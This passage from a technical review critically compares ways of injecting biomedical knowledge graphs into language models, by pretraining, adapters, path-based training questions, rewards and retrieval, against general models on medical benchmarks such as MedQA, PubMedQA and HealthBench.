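The simplest method is to use a template to turn each triple into a sentence, such as "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes" or "Type 2 diabetes can cause chronic kidney disease", and add these sentences to the training text. Training uses the same masked-word or next-word objective as biomedical pretraining. If the training program hides "anaemia" in "Chronic kidney disease can cause anaemia", the sentence contains few other clues, so the model has to learn the relation to lower its loss.

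Feeding a graph's content to the model as text is also the most common approach. *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that combined language models with SNOMED CT, the vocabulary of clinical terms. In 28 of them, the researchers put its content into the model's input, mostly by adding the names and descriptions of concepts to the training text. Only 19 studies compared results with and without SNOMED CT. Of these, 17 reported gains of 0.87% to 131.66%, but most of the studies did not test for statistical significance. The most frequent task was matching words in a text to the right medical concept, which has little to do with whether a model makes false statements.

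The fourth triple shows what a graph leaves out. Doctors prescribe metformin to patients with mild kidney disease, lower the dose as kidney function declines, and stop the drug when kidney function becomes very poor. A textbook would give the thresholds, but a triple has no place for a dose, a degree of severity or the kind of patient. A model that learned "Metformin is contraindicated in chronic kidney disease" perfectly would give wrong advice for many patients.

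### Pulling related names together

Other methods train an encoder's representations, the lists of numbers it produces for a word or passage. Two representations can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In contrastive training, the program collects pairs that belong together and adjusts the weights so that each pair becomes more similar and mismatched pairs become less so. A widely used loss for a batch of *B* pairs is

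L(align) = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(eᵢ, gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(eᵢ, gⱼ)/τ) ]

where eᵢ and gᵢ are the two representations in pair *i*, and τ is a small number that sharpens the differences. Suppose a batch contains metformin, type 2 diabetes and anaemia, and τ is 0.1. If metformin has a similarity of 0.6 with its own partner and 0.5 and 0.4 with the other two, the fraction is 403 / (403 + 148 + 55) = 0.67, and the loss for metformin is 0.41. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.001.

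The methods differ in what they pair up. SapBERT (2021) pairs synonyms. It started from PubMedBERT and trained with a related loss on the names of all the concepts in UMLS, about 4 million. It would learn from the invented graph that "metformin" and the brand name "Glucophage" belong together, but it would learn nothing from the triples, since it uses only names. Learning synonyms is very useful for entity linking, which means finding the right database entry for a name in a text. In Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina's tests on disease names in research abstracts, PubMedBERT put the right entry first 49.5% of the time and SapBERT 71.6%. On tweets about drug side effects, where people use everyday words, the figures were 16.1% and 39.6%.

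*BioLORD-2023* (Remy, Demuynck and Demeester, 2024) pairs each concept's name with a description of the concept, which can include facts from the graph's triples. Training moves the embedding of "metformin" closer to "a drug that treats type 2 diabetes" and further from the description of anaemia. Only about 5% of clinical concepts have a definition written by a person, so the team added 400,000 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote from SNOMED CT. Reviewers judged more than 80% of a sample of these good enough for patient education and more than 96% useful for machine learning, so the training data included some definitions unfit for patients.

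Remy and colleagues also report that contrastive training made the previous version of their model worse at judging whether two ordinary sentences meant the same thing, even when the sentences required no general knowledge. They think the training exaggerates the few aspects of meaning that distinguish medical concepts, at the expense of the others. To address this, they record the representations that the contrastively trained model gives to 4 million concepts, then train a copy of the model from before contrastive training to reproduce them directly. This takes less training, so the model should forget less. The resulting model improved on earlier ones in entity linking and in judging the similarity of concepts and sentences. Models like this are often used for search, so they can also retrieve facts for a general model.

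One of their training pairs has also become outdated. It matches ranitidine with a definition from UMLS, "an H2-antagonist substance frequently used to treat peptic ulcer". In April 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to withdraw ranitidine because it could contain a probable carcinogen. An editor can correct a graph entry in minutes, but a model trained on the old entry keeps the association until someone retrains it.

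### BALI: matching a sentence with a part of the graph

Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina's method, BALI, pairs a concept as it appears in a sentence with the same concept as it appears in the graph. They collected 1.67 million sentences from PubMed abstracts, in which a program had marked mentions of about 600,000 UMLS concepts. In the sentence "Chronic kidney disease was more common in older patients," the language model's representation of the concept is the average over the tokens of "chronic kidney disease". A graph neural network builds a second representation by combining the concept's own with those of up to three neighbours in the graph, in this example type 2 diabetes and metformin. The alignment loss makes the two representations more similar, while ordinary masked-word training continues on the same sentences. (The paper's formula for the loss pairs eⱼ with gⱼ in the denominator, which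 must be a misprint, because the loss would then never compare a concept with a wrong partner.) After training, they keep only the language model.

According to the BALI paper's equations, the graph network uses the neighbours but ignores the relation labels. Type 2 diabetes (a cause) and metformin (a drug to avoid) therefore enter the representation of chronic kidney disease in the same way. This part of the training can teach the model that the three are related, but not how. A variant of BALI keeps the labels by writing the triples as text for the language model to encode.

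The table gives question-answering accuracy before and after BALI training with the graph network. BioASQ consists of yes-or-no questions from biomedical experts. BioLinkBERT is an encoder like PubMedBERT but was also trained on citations between papers.

| Model | PubMedQA | MedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 63.1 → 65.2 | 38.1 → 39.8 | 67.8 → 74.0 |
| BioLinkBERT, base size | 63.3 → 64.4 | 40.0 → 43.1 | 65.9 → 73.6 |
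| BioLinkBERT, large size | 69.5 → 68.7 | 44.6 → 45.0 | 67.7 → 67.9 |

The two smaller models gained on every test, but the large one hardly changed. The variant with written-out triples did a little better on the large model, scoring 70.9% on PubMedQA and 45.5% on MedQA, though its BioASQ score fell to 66.0%. The PubMedQA gains are no larger than the typical variation between runs, about 2 to 4 points for the untreated models.

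Some of the improvement also came from training on more text. When Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina removed the alignment loss and kept only masked-word training, PubMedBERT reached 70.6% on BioASQ, so 2.8 of the 6.2 points gained did not depend on the graph. With only the alignment loss, the score fell to 64.5%, below that of the original model. This fits Remy and colleagues' observation that contrastive training alone damages a model's general understanding of language.

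The gains were much larger in entity linking. Without training on the task, PubMedBERT improved by an average of 13.1 points over five datasets and the base-size BioLinkBERT by 24.2. After task training, PubMedBERT's gain from BALI shrank to between 0 and 2.5 points. BALI also lowered SapBERT's accuracy at linking entities in tweets from 39.6% to 28.0%. In relation extraction, where a model decides which relation a sentence reports, PubMedBERT's F1 rose by 0.3 points for chemicals and proteins, 2.2 for drug interactions and 0.3 for genes and diseases. BALI seems to teach a model what medical names refer to, but to improve its answers to medical questions only slightly. The best BALI model scored 45.5% on MedQA, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4.

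### Adapters trained on parts of the graph

All of these methods change the whole model, which can cause forgetting. *Diversifying Knowledge Enhancement of Biomedical Language Models using Adapter Modules and Knowledge Graphs* (Vladika, Fichtl and Matthes, 2023) instead froze the model and trained adapters, which are small modules inserted between its layers. Adapters add only 1–2% to the number of weights, so the training ran on rented GPUs in Google Colab.

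The training task is to complete a triple. The model gets "metformin" and "treats" and must pick "type 2 diabetes" from the concepts in the graph. This is slow when the graph has very many concepts, so Vladika and colleagues cut the graph into 20 parts of similar size and trained one adapter on each. An additional layer then learns how much weight to give each adapter for each task.

Cutting the graph into parts loses some of its facts. The best split of the invented graph into halves has metformin and type 2 diabetes in one part and chronic kidney disease and anaemia in the other. The first adapter then learns that metformin treats diabetes, and the second that kidney disease can cause anaemia. The other two triples connect concepts in different parts, so neither adapter learns them. Vladika and colleagues used a partitioning program that keeps these losses small.

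They trained adapters for PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT on an extract of UMLS with 1.75 million triples, and on two extracts of OntoChem, a graph of relations drawn from biomedical papers. The UMLS adapters had these results:

| Task | PubMedBERT | with UMLS | BioLinkBERT | with UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cancer abstracts by topic (F1) | 82.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| PubMedQA (accuracy) | 55.8 | 62.8 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
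| BioASQ (accuracy) | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| MedNLI (accuracy) | 84.2 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 83.8 |

The adapters raised the score in 14 of 24 comparisons across two models, three graph extracts and four tasks. Only five of these gains were statistically significant, four of them with UMLS, so the paper's conclusion that the adapters "consistently improved the results" is too strong. On PubMedQA the gains were 7 points, but the models without adapters scored 55.8% and 56.8%, about what a model would get by answering "yes" every time. The adapters may have helped the models to learn the task at all from very few training questions.

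The content of the graphs also makes it unclear what the models learned. The UMLS extract contains only the 20 most common relations, and "treats" is not among them. The most common relation links a disease to the part of the body where it occurs, and others link a procedure to its method or a drug to its form. In one of the OntoChem extracts, the most common relation is "relates to".

Two of the paper's examples illustrate the problem with treating such a graph as settled knowledge. In the first, the question is whether diazepam can help patients with traumatic brain injury. BioLinkBERT wrongly answered "no", and the version with OntoChem adapters answered "yes", probably because the graph contains the triple (diazepam, treats, brain injury). But the passage accompanying the question describes an animal experiment, and the triple doesn't show whether its evidence comes from animals or from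 a large trial in patients.

In the second example, the adapters led the model to answer correctly that axitinib does not prolong the lives of patients with pancreatic cancer. The graph does not link axitinib to any cancer, and Vladika and colleagues suggest that the model inferred the answer from this absence. But axitinib is an approved treatment for kidney cancer, so the same inference would produce a false statement about that disease.

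### DRAGON: training on text and graph together

*Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining* (Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) introduces DRAGON, a model that takes a passage and the related part of a graph and passes information between them in both directions. In training, the model must fill in words hidden from the text and tell real links hidden from the graph apart from false ones. For the invented graph, the text might be "She took metformin until tests showed ␣ disease", with the link from type 2 diabetes to chronic kidney disease removed. The model can use the graph to fill the gap in the text and the text to restore the missing link.

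To judge a possible link, DRAGON gives it a score that multiplies the representations of the head, relation and tail number by number and adds up the products:

score(h, r, t) = Σₖ hₖ · rₖ · tₖ

This score stays the same when the head and tail change places, so by itself it cannot distinguish "type 2 diabetes can cause chronic kidney disease" from the reverse. Yasunaga and colleagues also tried scores that depend on the order, and these worked almost as well on general questions.

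The biomedical version started from the large BioLinkBERT and was trained on PubMed abstracts and a UMLS graph with 300,000 concepts and 1 million links. It scored 47.5% on MedQA, up from 44.6% for BioLinkBERT, which is about 37 more correct answers out of 1,273. Scores also rose from 72.2% to 73.4% on PubMedQA and from 94.8% to 96.4% on BioASQ. GreaseLM, which has the same structure and uses the graph without the joint pretraining, scored 45.1%, 72.4% and 94.9% on the three tests. Those scores are at most half a point above BioLinkBERT's, so most of the gain comes from the joint pretraining.

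These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina's ten runs with the same BioLinkBERT model, PubMedQA scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, twice DRAGON's gain on that test.

Yasunaga and colleagues tested whether the graph's structure matters by training a model on the triples rewritten as sentences, using the masked-word objective. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, GreaseLM scored 66.9%, the model trained on sentences 70.1% and DRAGON 72.0%. On a test of common sense, the three scored 74.2%, 74.7% and 76.0%. The graph structure added one to two points on both tests, but Yasunaga and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with medical data. DRAGON is also an encoder, not a text generator, so its results are only indirect evidence about how often a model makes false statements.

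### Questions and reasoning built from paths

Since 2025, researchers applying graphs to generative models have mostly used them to produce training questions. Dedhia and colleagues start at a concept and follow one to three links at random. In the invented graph, a path could go from type 2 diabetes to chronic kidney disease to anaemia. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into an exam question, such as what is most likely making a woman tired and pale if she has had type 2 diabetes for twenty years and her iron stores are normal. Kidney disease does not appear in the question, so the model being trained has to supply that step.

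A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then writes out reasoning that follows the path to the answer. It might explain that diabetes has damaged the woman's kidneys, and that damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Two language models check each item, and the researchers keep it only if both approve. The fine-tuned model learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question.

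This restores much of the context that triples lack, but Gemini supplies that context. The invented graph determines the topic and the path but doesn't contain erythropoietin or the patient's age and symptoms. Any gain could therefore come from learning to imitate Gemini.

Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 24,000 such items. Their main test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions in 15 disease categories, generated from the same graph in the same way. They excluded training items that followed exactly the same path as a test question but allowed partial overlaps. The fine-tuned model beat the open models they tested by 10–20%, and also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written its training examples. However, o3 and Gemini had one attempt at each question, while the fine-tuned model could vote over as many as 16 answers. The improvement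 was largest on the hardest questions, but the original QwQ was bound to do badly on these because the researchers had defined hard questions as those it usually got wrong.

Questions from outside the graph are a better test. The table compares QwQ before and after graph training, first with a single answer per question and then with a majority vote.

| Test | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
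| MedQA | 85.6 → 82.7 | 87.1 → 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 71.0 → 76.0 | 78.0 → 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 69.3 → 71.0 | 71.6 → 73.3 |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | 90.5 → 90.6 | 91.6 → 92.9 |

The model got worse on MedQA and improved a little on most of the other benchmarks. Dedhia and colleagues say the results were modest because these benchmarks mostly test recall, whereas their training teaches reasoning. But MedQA's long patient cases also need reasoning, so that score should have benefited most. The model may instead have learned the style of questions that Gemini writes from UMLS paths.

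*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking its questions from the training sets of existing medical benchmarks and using a graph only for the reasoning. GPT-4o picks out the medical concepts in each question and its answer, and a program finds the shortest paths between them in PrimeKG, a graph built for precision medicine. GPT-4o then discards irrelevant paths and writes an explanation based on the rest. In one example, the path links difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. Wu and colleagues kept an explanation only if GPT-4o could reach the right answer from it, which left 32,682 of about 45,000 items.

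Matching words to concepts in a graph also loses detail in this example. The patient has swelling of the optic disc in both eyes, which can be a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull, but the closest concept in the graph is "Abnormality of the optic disc", which could mean many different conditions.

Fine-tuning on MedReason raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B over eight tests from 45.8% to 51.2%, and that of Mistral 7B from 36.1% to 44.7%. None of the test questions came from the graph. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on data from HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model. GPT-4o had written the reasoning in that data without a graph, and the models averaged 49.9% and 42.1% after training on it. The graph's advantage is thus at most 1.3 points for Llama and 2.6 for Mistral, and the two datasets differ in size and in their questions. On MedQA, both models scored higher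 with the data made without a graph, by 1.8 and 1.2 points.

Doctors from seven specialties also compared explanations from the two datasets without knowing which was which, and those in every specialty preferred MedReason's for accuracy and clarity. This is good evidence that a graph helps GPT-4o write better explanations. It doesn't show that a model trained on those explanations makes fewer false statements, because the doctors judged the training data, not the trained models' answers.

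The approach has since spread to narrower tasks. In *RES-MR* (2026), for instance, GPT-5 writes reasoning based on a patient's history and facts retrieved from a medical knowledge graph, and a smaller model learns from that reasoning to recommend medicines.

### Paths as a reward

Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use the graph for the scoring. They generated 24,660 questions from UMLS paths of one to three links, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 14B on 19,660 of them, and kept 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The model writes two answers to each of these questions, and each answer earns

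R = R(answer) + R(path)

R(answer) is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. R(path) depends on the coverage, the share of the path's concept names that appear in the model's reasoning:

R(path) = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × [at least two names appear], 1.5)

The term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A further factor reduces the reward for repetitive text.

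The path from type 2 diabetes through chronic kidney disease to anaemia has three concepts, each counted as one name. If the reasoning mentions diabetes and kidney disease but not anaemia, the coverage is 2/3 and R(path) is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. With a correct answer, the total is 1.2. If the reasoning mentions all three, R(path) is 1.5.

The reward for the path encourages a model to discuss the right concepts but doesn't ensure that what it writes about them is true, because the formula checks for their names but not for the relations between them. "Anaemia causes kidney disease, which causes diabetes" would earn the full 1.5, although both relations are backwards. A wrong answer that mentions all three concepts earns 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions none of them earns 0.1. If these were the model's two attempts, training would favour the wrong one.

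Kansal and Jha tested only on ICD-Bench, which comes from the same graph as their training questions. Qwen3 14B scored 76.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on all the questions and 83.6% when they used reinforcement learning for the last 5,000. They trained on paths of up to three links, but the model did best on paths of five, answering 89.3% of 225 questions correctly. It also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, on these longer paths. The gain does not seem to come from memorised paths, since accuracy was 82.0% on test questions that shared no triples with a training question and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three. The model could still have learned how the question generator tends to construct its answers, and only a test from another source could rule this out.

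Most of the improvement also came without the path reward. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning alone gave 70.9% accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers raised this to 79.5%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.2%. The results depended heavily on the choice of rewards. When Kansal and Jha combined the path reward with an answer reward that didn't penalise mistakes, accuracy fell to 68.0%, and a mixture of four rewards reduced it to 55.2%.

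Dedhia and colleagues also printed two of the model's answers in full. One concerns a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer who may need a drug to rebuild muscle. The model correctly picks the risk that anabolic steroids pose to an unborn child, but its reasoning wrongly describes her as "not yet of childbearing age". The question came from a path of five links that passes through brain tumours and an unrelated cancer drug. The researchers had noticed that paths of more than three links often include loosely related concepts like these, so they left such paths out of the training data, though not out of the test.

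A reward can check statements instead of names. *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung diseases, combines a reward for the correct diagnosis with one for agreement with a graph of lung diseases. A program extracts the medical claims from the model's reasoning and computes

R(graph) = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

If the graph fully supports two of four claims and partly supports a third, the reward is 2.5/4 = 0.625. This method comes closer to rewarding factual accuracy in generated text than any other way of training on a graph, because a reversed relation should no longer count as supported.

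It also makes the graph the standard of truth. A correct claim about erythropoietin would lower the model's score if the graph had no entry for the hormone, so the model may learn to avoid true statements that the graph doesn't cover. A model can also raise its score by making fewer claims, since a single supported claim earns the full reward. Errors in the graph become errors in the reward, which matters most in fields with no expert-curated graph. Developers in those fields increasingly use language models to extract triples from text, but *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes this as still too unreliable for rigorous specialist use.

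## The case for a general model that looks facts up

Whatever the training method, a model trained on a graph must be trained again to reflect any correction to it, such as the one for ranitidine. People who favour general models therefore conclude that facts that may change belong outside the weights. They think a large general model has probably already been trained on most of the public biomedical literature, because developers collect text from across the web, where PubMed's abstracts are free to read. Such a model still lacks facts that are very rare or newer than its training text, and it can't reliably identify the sources of the facts it has learned. A program can fill these gaps by fetching facts when a user asks a question and adding them to the prompt.

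Supporters also object to pretraining and fine-tuning. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, point to the amount of computing that pretraining requires. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph–based thought*, concede that fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations, but warn that it is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, as happened with BioMistral on PubMedQA. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, argue that biomedical pretraining has brought only incremental improvements because the knowledge stays in the model's weights with no source attached.

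This view combines two claims, that general models already know a lot of medicine and that retrieval improves their answers. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

### What general models score

In April 2026, the testing company Vals AI stopped running MedQA on new models because scores had reached a ceiling. Its final leaderboard, *MedQA*, shows OpenAI's o1 at 96.5% and GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.4%, all of them general models. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7%.

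Smaller general models have improved too. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, which a hospital could download and run on its own computers, scored 82.9%. Meditron, a medical model with more than three times as many weights, scored 70.2% in 2023. The smallest models still do worse, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 62.6%.

The top scores probably overstate what the models know. Vals AI warns that MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions may be in the models' training text. The company also drew 2,000 questions from a dataset whose official test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 must come from the parts that developers use for training and tuning.

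A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is self-consistent. In a second test, Vals AI had GPT-4o add racial stereotypes to the questions without changing the correct answers. No model did better with the added text, and o1, which led the main test, did significantly worse for all five racial groups tested.

HealthBench scores are further from their ceiling in points. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and for its predecessors. The table shows length-adjusted scores, with the unadjusted scores in brackets. HealthBench Hard is a harder subset of the HealthBench conversations, and HealthBench Professional consists of tasks for clinicians.

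| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the physicians' criteria. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains at the same rate below that. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so its score rises by 240/500 × 2.99, or 1.4 points. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 would beat both newer models on HealthBench. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling, above which differences between models mean little, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. None of these scores measures how often a model makes false statements.

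On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 inside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone and higher than physicians, according to the benchmark's abstract as reproduced on the website Wizwand. The physicians worked on tasks in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI made both the test and the winning system, but the test's developers deliberately favoured examples that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models, which should have lowered those models' scores.

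General models have also beaten tools built for doctors. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, assistants that answer from medical papers and edited clinical articles. A version with newer models appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives its main results. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench conversations, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%. These HealthBench scores are not comparable with OpenAI's.

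According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, OpenEvidence has asked for the study to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method. One of the study's peer reviewers, whose comments are in the *Peer Review File* (2026), also found fundamental flaws in the design and conclusions, but allowed that the basic observation about general models' high scores might be right. If so, the study supports using a general model but not the claim that looking facts up makes it more accurate. OpenEvidence and UpToDate, the systems built around looking things up, scored lower than the general models. That could be because the language models inside them are weaker, but it shows that retrieval doesn't automatically make a system more accurate.

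### Retrieval from a graph, step by step

Retrieval can fetch passages from papers or triples from a knowledge graph. Graph retrieval has five steps, and Soman and colleagues' KG-RAG is a clear example. Suppose someone asks, "Can my mother take metformin now that she has chronic kidney disease?" and the graph is the invented one with four triples.

First, the program links the question to concepts in the graph. KG-RAG recognises only diseases. GPT-3.5 Turbo picks out the disease name, and a small encoder turns it into 384 numbers, which the program uses to find the closest disease in the graph. In tests, this found the right entry 99.7% of the time. Here it finds chronic kidney disease. If GPT-3.5 Turbo finds no disease, the program uses the five diseases closest in meaning to the whole question.

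Second, the program looks up the concept's neighbours. In the invented graph, three of the four triples include chronic kidney disease. In the real graph, SPOKE, which merges 41 biomedical databases into 42 million concepts and 160 million links, a common disease can have very many neighbours, so Soman and colleagues filter them by quality. For example, they keep a treatment only if it has reached late-stage clinical testing, and they leave out gene-disease links that software extracted from papers.

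Third, the program prunes what it found. It turns each triple into a short sentence and compares the sentence's representation with the question's. It keeps a triple only if it is among the most similar quarter and its cosine similarity is at least 0.5. If a disease has 400 links, at most 100 remain. In the example, the program keeps only one of the three triples, which should be the one about metformin, since only that one mentions both the drug and the disease.

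Fourth, the program writes the surviving triples into the prompt, along with the names of the databases they came from. Real triples are rather clumsily worded, such as "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". Finally, the language model answers the question using the added text and what it learned in training. It would probably answer that the questioner's mother shouldn't take metformin, and name the source.

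That answer would be wrong if the mother's kidney disease were mild, because the retrieved triple doesn't include severity. A large general model might correct the answer from its own knowledge, because it was probably trained on the dosing guidelines.

Biomedical pretraining can still be useful in a retrieval system whose main model has had no medical training, because a small biomedical encoder can help choose which retrieved facts to keep. Soman and colleagues compared a general encoder with one based on PubMedBERT for this pruning step. They scored each answer by dividing the number of items it shared with the correct list by the number of different items in the two lists together. For questions about one disease, the PubMedBERT version averaged 0.67 and the general one 0.61. Joy and Su also use a descendant of PubMedBERT for pruning.

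### Two tests of graph retrieval

Soman and colleagues tested KG-RAG on 311 true-or-false questions and 306 five-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with retrieval.

| Model | True or false | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89 → 94 | 31 → 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 → 95 | 63 → 79 |
| GPT-4 | 90 → 95 | 68 → 74 |

All three models improved on both tests, but the questions suit the method. Soman and colleagues made them from databases of links among diseases, genes and drugs, the same kind of information that SPOKE contains. A question about which gene is linked to a disease needs only that one link, whereas a MedQA case needs many facts and a judgment about the patient.

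With retrieval, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice questions. Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 followed the text in the prompt more closely. They report that the difference is highly statistically significant, but they tested this on 1,000 random samples of the same 306 questions, which add no evidence beyond the questions themselves. The difference is about 15 answers and may be due to chance.

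Joy and Su's system, BTE-RAG, queries 61 databases through a service called BioThings Explorer each time it receives a question, instead of storing its own graph. This is what "federated" means in their title. An update to one of those databases can therefore reach the model without anyone rebuilding a graph. They tested the system on three sets of questions they made from DrugMechDB, where experts have recorded how drugs act step by step, and on GeneTuring, an existing test of knowledge about genes.

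The table shows results for two general models that OpenAI released in 2024, with and without retrieval. For questions about genes, it gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. Answers to the other questions can have several names, so the last two rows give the percentage of answers that an encoder scored at least 0.90 for similarity to the reference.

| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
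|---|---|---|
| Which gene matters most in how a drug treats a disease? (798 questions) | 51.0 → 75.8 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Which gene is linked to a disease? (GeneTuring) | 33 → 77 | 56 → 80 |
| Which substance in the body does a drug affect? (201 questions) | 13.9 → 25.4 | 14.9 → 26.4 |
| Which drug treats a disease through a given process? (842 questions) | 13.1 → 13.7 | 15.3 → 17.1 |

Retrieval helped a lot with genes and increased close matches for substances by more than 75%. For the drug questions, Joy and Su found no systematic advantage. The abstract reports that close matches rose by more than 10% for GPT-4o, from 129 to 144, but that is only 15 more answers out of 842.

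The tests also didn't measure how well the program finds the concepts in a question, because Joy and Su marked them in every question in advance. In a separate check, a language model identified all the necessary concepts in 89–99% of the questions, depending on the question set, so a complete system would probably lose some accuracy at this step.

In both studies, weaker models gained more from retrieval. On Soman and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the gains were 22 points for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for GPT-4. On Joy and Su's first set, they were 25 points for GPT-4o mini and 9 for GPT-4o. Biomedical pretraining also helped small models most, presumably because large models have already learned more of what either method supplies. Models from 2026 have learned even more, so they might gain even less on questions like these, but retrieval could still supply recent facts and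 sources. Neither study tested these possibilities.

### The same graph in the weights and in the prompt

These studies don't show whether a graph is more useful in the prompt than in the weights. To compare the two directly, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, built a graph from UMLS with 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations and used it both ways.

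The researchers turned the graph into text so that they could train it into the models' weights. Each concept got a block with its names, type, definitions and relations, such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus." (Opsoclonus-myoclonus is a rare disorder with jerking eyes and limbs.) The text came to about 100 million words. They continued the masked-word pretraining of BERT and BioBERT on it for one pass, which produced BERTUMLS and BioBERTUMLS, and then fine-tuned the models on each task.

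Klila and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a general generative model, without further training. They searched the graph for the part most similar to the question and put its triples in the prompt, a method they call GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation). They tested Llama only on the two question-answering tasks. The table gives the scores without and with UMLS for all six tasks from BLURB.

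| Task | BERT | BioBERT | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (accuracy) | 66.6 → 71.6 | 79.7 → 75.6 | 75.0 → 80.0 |
| PubMedQA (accuracy) | 50.7 → 53.0 | 52.8 → 54.2 | 51.2 → 54.4 |
| Drug interactions (F1) | 78.0 → 78.7 | 81.6 → 81.0 | not tested |
| Parts of a clinical trial (F1) | 72.0 → 72.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | not tested |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 82.3 → 82.5 | 88.4 → 90.4 | not tested |
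| Sorting cancer abstracts (F1) | 80.6 → 80.6 | 82.8 → 83.0 | not tested |

Klila and colleagues conclude that training on UMLS helps a general model, has mixed effects on a biomedical one, and is competitive with retrieval at best. They recommend training when a general model needs lasting medical competence, and retrieval when users need to see sources or the facts change often.

The BioASQ test set is too small to support much of this. It has 140 questions, so BERT's gain and Llama's gain are seven answers each, and BioBERT's loss is about six. Suppose retrieval corrected 12 of Llama's answers and spoiled 5, for a net gain of seven. If retrieval were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven. Klila and colleagues ran the encoders five times and report small variations between runs, but every run used the same 140 questions.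 They report no variation for Llama.

The paper also says that Llama with retrieval "even edges the BioBERT baseline" on BioASQ. The scores are 80.0% and 79.7%, a difference of less than half of one correct answer. BioBERT is a 2019 encoder with about one-seventieth as many weights as Llama, so one could equally say that ordinary biomedical pretraining plus fine-tuning did as well as a far larger model with a knowledge graph.

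Klila and colleagues argue that using the same graph for both methods isolates the effect of where the knowledge is stored. But the models also differ in size, design and original training text, and only the encoders learned from BioASQ's 670 training questions. To isolate the effect, they would need to train Llama on the UMLS text and compare it with the same Llama model using retrieval.

BioBERT's loss is also hard to explain. Klila and colleagues point out that the UMLS text is tiny compared with the 4.5 billion words BioBERT had already been trained on, which would account for a small gain but not for a drop of four points. Training on short fragments may have made the model worse at handling ordinary sentences, or the drop may be due to chance. BERT's gain is easier to believe, but at 5.0 points it closes less than half of the 13.1-point lead that BioBERT got from pretraining on papers.

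The PubMedQA results are weaker still. All six scores in the table are below the 55.2% that always answering "yes" would get on Jin and colleagues' labelled questions. Llama's rise from 51.2% to 54.4% could simply mean that it answered "yes" more often. Three of the four encoder results also show no variation over five runs. Scores on this test usually differ from run to run, so the runs may not have been independent.

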